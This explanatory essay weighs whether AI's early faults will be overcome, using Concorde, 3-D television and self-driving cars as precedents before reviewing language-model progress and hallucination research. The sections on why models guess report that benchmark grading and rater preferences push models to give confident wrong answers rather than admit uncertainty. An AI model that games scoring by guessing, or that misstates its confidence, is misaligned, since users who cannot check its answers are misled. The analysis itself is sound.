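Concorde's speed almost exactly made up for its poor lift-to-drag ratio, since its engines ran for less than half as long as a subsonic airliner's. But they needed twice the fuel for the same thrust, and the plane weighed nearly twice as much per seat, so it burned almost four times as much fuel per seat. A plane flying faster than sound creates shock waves, and the energy in them comes from its fuel. Designers can reduce this drag but can't eliminate it.

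A supersonic aircraft's shock waves reach the ground as a sonic boom. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973 and nearly all the others followed. The manufacturers built 20, of which 14 entered airline service.

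Concorde also got little benefit from Wright's law because so few were sold. At the rate Wright found for airplanes, the 200th Concorde would have cost about half as much to build as the 20th, but it would have burned just as much fuel and made the same sonic boom.

In 1997 a round trip on Concorde between New York and London cost $7,995, more than thirty times the cheapest fare on an ordinary plane. Enough people bought tickets that British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde for much of the 1980s and 1990s, but taxpayers had already covered more than £1 billion in development costs. A crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people, and by the time Concorde returned to service in late 2001, demand for business travel had slumped.

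Concorde's high costs had a physical cause, the drag on an aircraft at supersonic speed. Airliners have become much safer and burn far less fuel per seat since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, but they fly no faster. A technology can therefore improve for decades in most respects while making no progress in one. An important question for AI is whether anything limits its reliability as drag limits an airliner's speed. The example of the human brain suggests that no law of physics does, but today's type of model could still have such a limit.

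### 3-D television

Manufacturers began selling 3-D televisions in 2010, a few months after the film *Avatar* filled cinemas. A 3-D set shows each eye a slightly different picture. Most of the early ones alternated the two pictures 120 times a second while battery-powered glasses blocked one eye at a time. The glasses cost up to $150 a pair. They also dimmed the picture, because each eye saw nothing at least half the time.

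People complained most about the glasses that 3D televisions required, and manufacturers largely fixed that problem. From 2011, some sets used polarized light, which worked with glasses costing a few dollars, but the picture was less sharp because each eye got only 540 of the screen's 1,080 lines. Some viewers still got headaches because their eyes had to turn inward as if an object were close while staying focused on the screen. For example, the object might seem to be a meter and a half away when the screen was three meters away.

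Sales of 3-D televisions looked excellent at first. The research firm DisplaySearch counted about 2 million sets shipped in 2010, 24 million in 2011 and 41 million in 2012. But buyers who wanted a good television often got 3-D whether they cared about it or not. About 1.5 million British households had a 3-D set in 2012. The BBC estimated that half of them watched the opening ceremony of the London Olympics in 3-D, but that only about 5% watched the Queen's Christmas message that way. ESPN closed its 3-D sports channel in 2013. The share of American television sales with 3-D fell from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2016, and the last big manufacturers dropped 3-D in January 2017.

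Those British households had already paid for their sets, so cost can't explain why they stopped watching. The main problem was a lack of demand, and fixing a product's faults doesn't help if people still don't much want it.

Language models as a whole don't have this problem, as even Covello came to accept. But 3-D television is a good precedent for many individual AI features, which companies add to software that customers were buying anyway. Sales of that software measure demand for the features about as poorly as the 41 million sets measured demand for 3-D.

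### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are harder to classify, because their developers missed nearly every deadline but some later got the cars to work.

| Date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, hoped his 11-year-old son would never need a driver's license, which gave his team four and a half years | The project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
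| December 2015 | Elon Musk expected "complete autonomy" at Tesla in about two years | Tesla's first robotaxi rides came in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| August 2016 | Ford would mass-produce cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021 | Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| September 2016 | Lyft's president said self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
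| November 2017 | General Motors would run robotaxis at large scale in 2019 | It stopped paying for them in December 2024, after one had dragged a pedestrian |
| April 2019 | Musk expected over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | There were none |

Waymo was also too optimistic. In 2018 it said it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its service, enough for a million trips a day. In September 2026 it had about 4,000 vehicles and, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, which is about 70,000 a day.

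#### Why the last part took so long

By 2015 the best self-driving prototypes could handle ordinary traffic for long stretches, but engineers still had to deal with a very large number of situations that each come up rarely. Suppose that ten kinds of trouble each occur once every 10,000 miles, and that a thousand other kinds each occur once every million miles. Each group then causes one problem per 1,000 miles. A test car will meet all ten common kinds within about 29,000 miles on average, but fixing them all will only halve the number of problems. The car will need about 7.5 million miles on average to meet all thousand rare kinds, more than 250 times as far.

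Proving that a car is safe takes longer still. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone to show that they were safer than human drivers. If the death rate is r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance needed is about 275 million miles. By June 2026, seventeen years after Google started the project, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Even with no deaths, it would still have been just short of that distance.

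Rare situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars have entered flooded streets, passed school buses with their stop arms out, and shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. The company's freeway record shows it trying to fix a known fault. Waymo started carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused these rides in May 2026 because cars were driving into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to update the software, and returned to freeways in July. Then three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles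 banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere else.

#### How safe the cars are now

On city streets the record is very good. These are Waymo's own figures through June 2026, with human drivers' rates for the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
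| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. None of the comparisons includes freeways.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has checked the claim separately. Companies have to report every contact, however slight, but people often don't report small collisions, so the researchers read 736 reports on automated vehicles and kept the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only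 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The study's abstract, in *Rise of the machines*, adds that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did.

Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes in both analyses, so the comparison would have to be very biased to hide that they were worse than ordinary drivers on the streets they use. Critics fairly point out that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. A sober driver in a new car would be a harder test. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, also told reporters that such totals can hide embarrassing failures in unusual situations, according to Infobae. The freeway ban is a good example.

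Total crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. Waymo's crash rate per mile has been falling, but the number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because there were more cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Likewise, language models can hallucinate less often per answer and still produce more false statements each year as people use them more.

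#### Which side the case helps

Growth was fast once the service worked, but it has slowed. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gives 50,000 for May 2024. Rides therefore grew fivefold in each of those two years. eWeek expected a million a week by early 2026 if the rate continued, but the actual figure was about half that, roughly double the April 2025 figure. The business also has faults that safety figures don't cover, such as empty miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, with nearly half of the miles driven without a passenger.

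Driverless cars support the argument that people can overcome a technology's early shortcomings, but weaken it as a guide to how soon. Someone who concluded in 2021 that the cars would never work was wrong, but so was someone who had planned to live without a car by then, and the second mistake would have caused much more inconvenience. Several well-funded companies gave up, so Waymo's success doesn't guarantee that any particular AI company will succeed.

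Self-driving cars are a closer precedent for hallucination than anything in the history of phones. Both technologies rely on systems that learned from data, and these usually do well but fail in cases that nobody listed in advance. Waymo reduced the problem by limiting its cars to certain cities, mapping the streets beforehand and having staff give guidance when a car's software can't resolve a situation. AI companies can similarly restrict their models to narrower jobs, though a general-purpose assistant loses some of its appeal that way.

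Developers of language models, unlike those of driverless cars, can have a useful product before they solve the rare cases. A driverless car that makes a serious mistake every 10,000 miles is useless because it will kill people, but a language model that errs far more often can still be worth using where its answers are easy to check. Developers still have to solve the rare cases before anyone can safely stop checking, and the record of driverless cars suggests allowing several times as long for that as the companies say.

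### How good technology forecasts have been

The people who made those promises had something to sell, so independent forecasters might be expected to do better. The best-known test uses a list from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright had eight experts grade the forecasts in 2002. Each expert rated every forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

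About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation for months at a time and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds between one to five and five to one. Five to one is a probability of 83%, so they must have put the items on the main list above that, which would make them badly overconfident. This counts against a kinder reading that Muehlhauser considers first, on which they thought each forecast likely without expecting nearly all to come true. Their skill is harder to judge, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, and some forecasts were too vague for the judges to agree on.

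The average also combines fields with very different results. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications had come true, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields, and credited this to long, steady declines in the cost of the underlying parts. That is encouraging for AI faults that depend on the price of computing, but it doesn't justify the same optimism about every fault in computer-based technology.

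Kahn and Wiener wrote their list of 100 innovations before anyone knew which would succeed, so it doesn't suffer from the selection bias in a list of computers, the internet and phones. Forty-five percent of the innovations succeeded within 33 years, which is a better base rate for technologies that experts expect than three out of three. It still isn't quite the right base rate for the argument from early shortcomings, since most of the 100 were ideas and not products with known faults. To get that rate, someone would have to take every new product from a particular period, record its first users' complaints, and only then look up what happened to it.

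Other futurists have poor records too, although their supporters seldom count the misses. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for forecasting from exponential trends, with being right about 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%. Strict marking of the same list can give a figure of about 7%. Much of the difference depends on whether predictions get credit for being roughly right or a few years late. Equally strict marking gives roughly 3% for the part of the physicist Michio Kaku's *Visions* (1997) that was covered, and 10% for Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998).

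Two of the wrong predictions show how a trend can mislead. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. It rose by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the rate didn't increase. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get much cheaper, but concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, whereas people bought cellphones instead.

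Forecasters who worked on the technology did better. Bill Gates was wrong about spam, but in 1995 he and other Microsoft executives saw that the web browser could become a platform for other software and threaten Windows. But expertise isn't enough. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain significant market share.

### The case against inevitability

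Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that better technical knowledge would not settle the dispute over AI, because the two sides disagree mostly about history. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists", and set them against a looser group of skeptics. The dispute is about artificial general intelligence, and everyone in it has to take a position on three questions:

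- whether a machine can be intelligent at all, and how we would know;
- how far into the future it makes sense to predict;
- whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stall.

A transformationalist needs a favorable answer to all three questions, and someone who calls the outcome inevitable needs to be certain of those answers. If the chance of being right on each question is 80% and the questions are independent, the chance of being right on all three is 51%.

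Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then leveling off, but he thinks progress as a whole stays exponential because new technologies keep replacing old ones. His longtime opponent Theodore Modis thinks the whole process is an S-curve. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

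Modis himself called that forecast notional, and the difficulty is a general one. An S-curve with ceiling K that starts at 1 follows

size = K / (1 + (K − 1)/2^n),

where n is the number of doublings that an exponential curve would have made by then. After three doublings the exponential curve is at 8, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is at 7.9, and one with a ceiling of 100 is at 7.5. Real data are rarely good enough to tell these apart. After ten doublings the three are at 1,024, 506 and 91. So the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is good evidence of fast progress so far, but it contains little information about where progress will stop. This cuts both ways, since a skeptic can't read the ceiling off the curve either.

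Fisher and Severini also cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which they take as a sign that innovation may slow down. But progress can stay steady if the number of researchers grows as the productivity of each one falls. The same economists estimated that doubling the density of chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet Moore's law held through most of that period. Fisher and Severini also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that AI would not outperform humans by learning from them. Language models have since solved open problems in mathematics, which weakens his argument.

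Their main criticism is right about anyone who thinks success is guaranteed. Altman, for example, described technological progress as unstoppable in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". The criticism is much weaker against the predictive version of the early-shortcomings argument, whose conclusion is only that people will *probably* overcome AI's faults. A model can stop inventing facts whether or not philosophers consider it intelligent, and steady improvement would be enough to overcome such faults, even without acceleration.

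They end by warning that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that expect powerful AI will race to build it first. Something like this happened with chips, when manufacturers kept investing partly because they expected their rivals to keep up with Moore's law. But the British and French governments kept funding Concorde for more than a decade, at several times the original estimate, and the money didn't solve the problem of drag.

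## Language models since 2022: which faults were fixed and which remain

In early 2024 Sam Altman and Ed Zitron had similarly low opinions of what AI could do. Business Insider reported that Altman compared it to a "barely useful cellphone", and Value The Markets' *OpenAI CEO warns that 'societal misalignments' could make artificial intelligence dangerous* reported that he asked his audience to "give us some time". A month later Zitron wrote in *Have We Reached Peak AI?* that in the past year he had met only one person who used ChatGPT, a writer looking for synonyms. He suspected that the products of the day were "the new terms of the present" and that nothing much better was coming. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the faults would last, so the years since then are a direct test of the early-shortcomings argument.

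### Five early faults

Between 2022 and 2024 critics complained most about arithmetic, multi-step reasoning, coding, garbled images and invented facts.

| Fault | Early measurement | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 59% of three-digit multiplications correct (GPT-4, 2023) | 49 of 50 research calculations in physics correct (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
| Multi-step reasoning | 3% on ARC-AGI-2 (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% on the same test (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
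| Coding | 2% of real bug reports resolved (Claude 2, October 2023) | 49.1% on a much harder test (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| Garbled images | Extra fingers and unreadable lettering common in 2022 (no standard score) | Mostly gone from still images by 2025 (no standard score) |
| Invented facts | Guessed on 98% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly (GPT-4o, October 2024) | 4% to 59% on a different test (leading models, autumn 2026) |

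The arithmetic figure for GPT-4 comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023). A pocket calculator from 1975 would have scored 100% on the same problems. Models improved partly by writing out the intermediate steps and partly by running short programs that do the arithmetic exactly. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. It got 49 right. Several of its answers had first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

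For coding, the early score comes from SWE-bench, which gives models real bug reports from open-source projects and runs each project's own tests on their fixes. By the end of 2025 the best models solved about 80% of the problems in a cleaned-up version. In February 2026 OpenAI said that version was no longer a useful measure, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests rejected correct fixes. A newer test, Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Even the best models still fall well short of that standard, though models in 2023 were so much weaker that it would hardly have been worth testing them against it.

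There was no widely used score for image generation. Image generators of 2022 drew hands with six fingers and shop signs in alphabets that don't exist, and by the spring of 2025 the leading ones could produce a legible menu. Video took longer to improve. Zitron wrote in 2024 that AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year", in a passage collected by simianwords, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. When OpenAI showed its video generator Sora that February, Gary Marcus predicted that its trouble with physics would last, and about a year later he judged in *Review of past predictions* that it had. AI video has improved a great deal since then, and people now use it for low-budget commercial work. Someone replying to simianwords pointed out that OpenAI has nevertheless closed Sora, and took this as a sign that few people want AI video except for jokes and misinformation. If that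 is right, the remaining problem is closer to weak demand, as with 3-D television, than to a technical fault.

### Puzzles and proofs

Of the faults that researchers have measured, weak reasoning was fixed fastest. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved 57% of a set of grade-school word problems, and GPT-4 solved 92% in March 2023, so researchers needed harder tests, such as ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

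ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

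These numbers probably overstate how much reasoning in general has improved. The designers pick puzzles that current models fail, so the first scores are bound to be low, and companies can train their models on similar puzzles. Models had already improved a lot on ARC-AGI-2 when they scored almost zero on its successor.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are harder to discount, because nobody could have trained a model on the answers. On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast a computer can solve a basic problem in logic. In November the startup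 Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. The same month, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859.

Software can often check calculations, programs and proofs, so developers can train models on millions of such problems with reinforcement learning. This is a plausible reason these faults went away so quickly, and it suggests looking at how developers score a model when it doesn't have the answer.

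### Is hallucination inevitable?

In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In January 2024 *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) presented what looked like a proof that nobody could fix this fault. The next month Zitron also argued that nobody could fix it, and called such inventions "hard limits" in an essay quoted by Every's *What the Media Is Getting Wrong About AI* (2024).

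They count any difference between a model's answer and the correct one as a hallucination. The proof uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century. Write every possible model in a numbered list and every possible question in another, then fill in a table with the answers. Here is a corner of it, with numbers as the answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
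|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **1** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Each correct answer in the bottom row is the diagonal number in its column plus 1. Model 1 is therefore wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on, so every model is wrong about something. If the correct answer to question 3 must instead differ from the answers of models 1, 2 and 3, and likewise for every other question, then each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. More training data doesn't help, because the better-trained model is also in the list.

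The proof is valid, but it constructs the correct answers so that they differ from the models' outputs. It shows that for any model there is some possible set of correct answers that the model fails to match, but not that the model fails on the correct answers in our world, where the date of the Battle of Trafalgar doesn't depend on what a model outputs. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, the same proof would apply to people.

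Xu and colleagues do give real tasks that no fast model can do, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 30 there are about a billion strings, so a model that has to answer quickly will get the list wrong unless it declines to answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't cover models that look things up in outside sources. They still recommend against letting a model make safety-critical decisions without a person or some other outside check. That seems sensible because of how often models make mistakes in practice, which the theorem doesn't address.

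*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes. This is possible even if a model gets infinitely many questions wrong, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that half of all questions are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on, halving each time. A model that gets every question longer than 30 characters wrong, and no others, will make a mistake only about once in a billion questions. Real questions are longer, but the same argument works with a longer cutoff.

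Their result also has a weakness, because "enough" may be far more data than anyone has. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that if Xu and colleagues are right, developers should aim to manage and disclose hallucination instead of eliminating it. That would be a reasonable aim even if Xu and colleagues were wrong. Neither theorem helps much in predicting how often next year's models will make things up, because that requires knowing why current models do it.

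### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful explanation so far. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

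Part of the explanation concerns pretraining. To produce only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true ones from false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this exact by turning any language model into a true-or-false classifier, which labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test the classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and prove that

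error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (share of the mixture misclassified) − (number of acceptable answers / number of wrong ones) − (miscalibration).

A question about someone's birthday has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the mixture of acceptable and wrong answers, the model will make errors at least 0.20 − 2/364, or about 19.5%, of the time, minus a term for miscalibration. Miscalibration is a mismatch between the probabilities a model gives to outcomes and how often they occur. Pretraining keeps it small, since a miscalibrated model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

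Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate the resulting error rate using Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's wrong, because his appears many times.

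Some of a language model's false answers come from the way it receives text. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, when it has one. The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out and counts correctly. More reasoning fixed that fault, but it can't produce a stranger's birthday, so a model asked for one should answer "I don't know".

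A model can always answer "I don't know". A program that answered what it could from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining and no later training. They argue that it survives the later stages because of how the industry grades its models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 1% sure of an answer still scores better on average by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

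They propose to write a confidence target, t, into the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p should then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering, and one that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point.

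OpenAI illustrated the problem in a post about the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. Its newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

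*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training on their ratings also rewards a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts of GPT-4 that fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. The model therefore had usable information about its own uncertainty, and later training made that information less reliable.

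Blaming the benchmarks is a little convenient for researchers at an AI company, since companies choose whether to train for leaderboards. But if the researchers are right about the cause, companies that train their models differently should get very different results.

### How often current models guess

They do. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer, out of all those it didn't answer correctly:

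| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The first figure is from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

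Suppose that two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40 questions, or about 24, so 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. The second gives wrong answers to 4% of them, or one or two, so fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong. Only the second model is much use to someone who can't check the answers.

A low rate can also mean that a model knows little, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. On SimpleQA in October 2024, Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku had a rate of about 21% but answered only 5% of the questions correctly. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain Google's figures, since Artificial Analysis called Gemini 4 Carbon "the new #1" in the same post.

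The highest hallucination rate among leading models is about fifteen times the lowest, although all of them learned by predicting text. If hallucination were a hard limit on what statistics can do with text, their rates would be roughly the same. Zitron was therefore wrong that nobody can fix this fault, or at least the large part of it that consists of guessing instead of declining to answer.

But the results are almost as bad for the idea that hallucination fades as models get smarter. GPT-6.2 Astra, which got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup, had the highest hallucination rate in the table. Similarly, OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 made things up on 33% of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for its weaker predecessor, o1. OpenAI's rate has fallen since GPT-4o's 98% in 2024, although the questions were different, but far more slowly than the company's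 reasoning scores have risen. The rate was still 59% over a year after three OpenAI researchers had explained the cause and proposed a remedy.

So hallucination is more like the unencrypted phone numbers that cloners stole than like battery life, which improved along with the rest of the phone, or the drag on Concorde. Engineers knew how to prevent the cloning, but it ended only when carriers decided to replace the system. Some companies may have been slow to make their models more cautious because a cautious model also gives fewer correct answers. A model that declines ten questions on which it was 50% sure avoids five errors but loses five correct answers, and customers comparing products may notice the lost answers first.

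AA-Omniscience leaves out many kinds of error. When the writer Molly White had an AI proofread a newsletter in 2024, it flagged the year in several correct 2024 dates as a probable typo for 2023. In such mistakes the model misreads a document it has been given, and answering "I don't know" more often does little to prevent them. Searching the web helps with missing facts but, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that has learned to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing.

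### How the skeptics' forecasts turned out

Zitron made the clearest predictions that AI would stop improving. In March 2024 he gave it "three quarters to prove itself" before a crash. On his podcast he named four "intractable problems" that would stop it from going much further: energy, computing power, hallucination and the shortage of training data. In December 2024 he wrote in *Godot Isn't Making it* that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year" and that the models weren't going to get better. The following August, he wrote in *Where's Your Ed At* that AI agents "don't work at all", citing Salesforce research in which they completed 58% of one-step tasks and 35% of longer ones. Agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year later.

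Zitron had some good evidence in December 2024, as Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI's next large model, later released as GPT-4.5, was falling short of the company's hopes. But he mistook the failure of one method for the end of progress. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model three months earlier, and Zitron dismissed the idea of combining it with a larger one. Stoll and Metcalfe made the same mistake in 1995, when they judged the internet by the technology then available. The shortage of training text was also real, but developers got around much of it by training models on problems with checkable answers, which they can produce in large numbers.

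In 2026, Luu graded Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and found him wrong about nearly everything that had come due. For example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. He thought Google's goal of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million by the end of the year.

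The reliability of this verdict depends on how Luu chose the predictions. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for either good or bad ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu dropped the predictions that ChatGPT had misread and those that nobody could test. Zitron's forecast that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money was left out because it was close to a tautology. Critics often cite it as a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years, but OpenAI did raise the money, so his supporters could have counted it as a success.

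The method has obvious weaknesses. There was only one grader, who openly despises Zitron's work, and the company that makes ChatGPT is one of Zitron's main targets. Luu expects the post to contain errors and has corrected one, about which model a forecast referred to. But Luu doesn't seem biased in favor of AI, having marked the optimist Ray Kurzweil just as harshly, at 7%, in an earlier review. The examples above are also easy to check without trusting Luu.

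A fair comparison needs the record of people who aren't skeptics. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes predictions for the following year, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among its forecasts from 2018 to 2024. Only 2 of its 10 forecasts from 2025 were clear hits. Forecasting AI is hard, and it is reasonable to miss about half the time on unlikely events. Zitron did worse mainly because he was so sure. Luu argues that someone who calls a rival forecast grounds for dismissal should almost never be wrong about it.

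Optimists have been overconfident as well, usually about dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that this hadn't happened by September 2025. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code in September 2026, but that was a year after the deadline, and Anthropic is not a typical company. Every, in its reply to Zitron, expected that people would work around hallucination once models could read much longer documents. Programmers now do, because they can run the code to see whether it works, but this is much less true of people with factual questions.

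Marcus is the best example of a skeptic who was partly right. In December 2022, before GPT-4 was released, he made seven predictions about it, including that it would still hallucinate often and would be unreliable at reasoning about the physical and mathematical world. By his own grading, the seven predictions largely held for every model released in 2024. He admits he was "flat out wrong" about investors, who gave OpenAI far more money than he expected. His prediction about hallucination would still hold for several of the leading models of late 2026, but the one about mathematics would be badly wrong.

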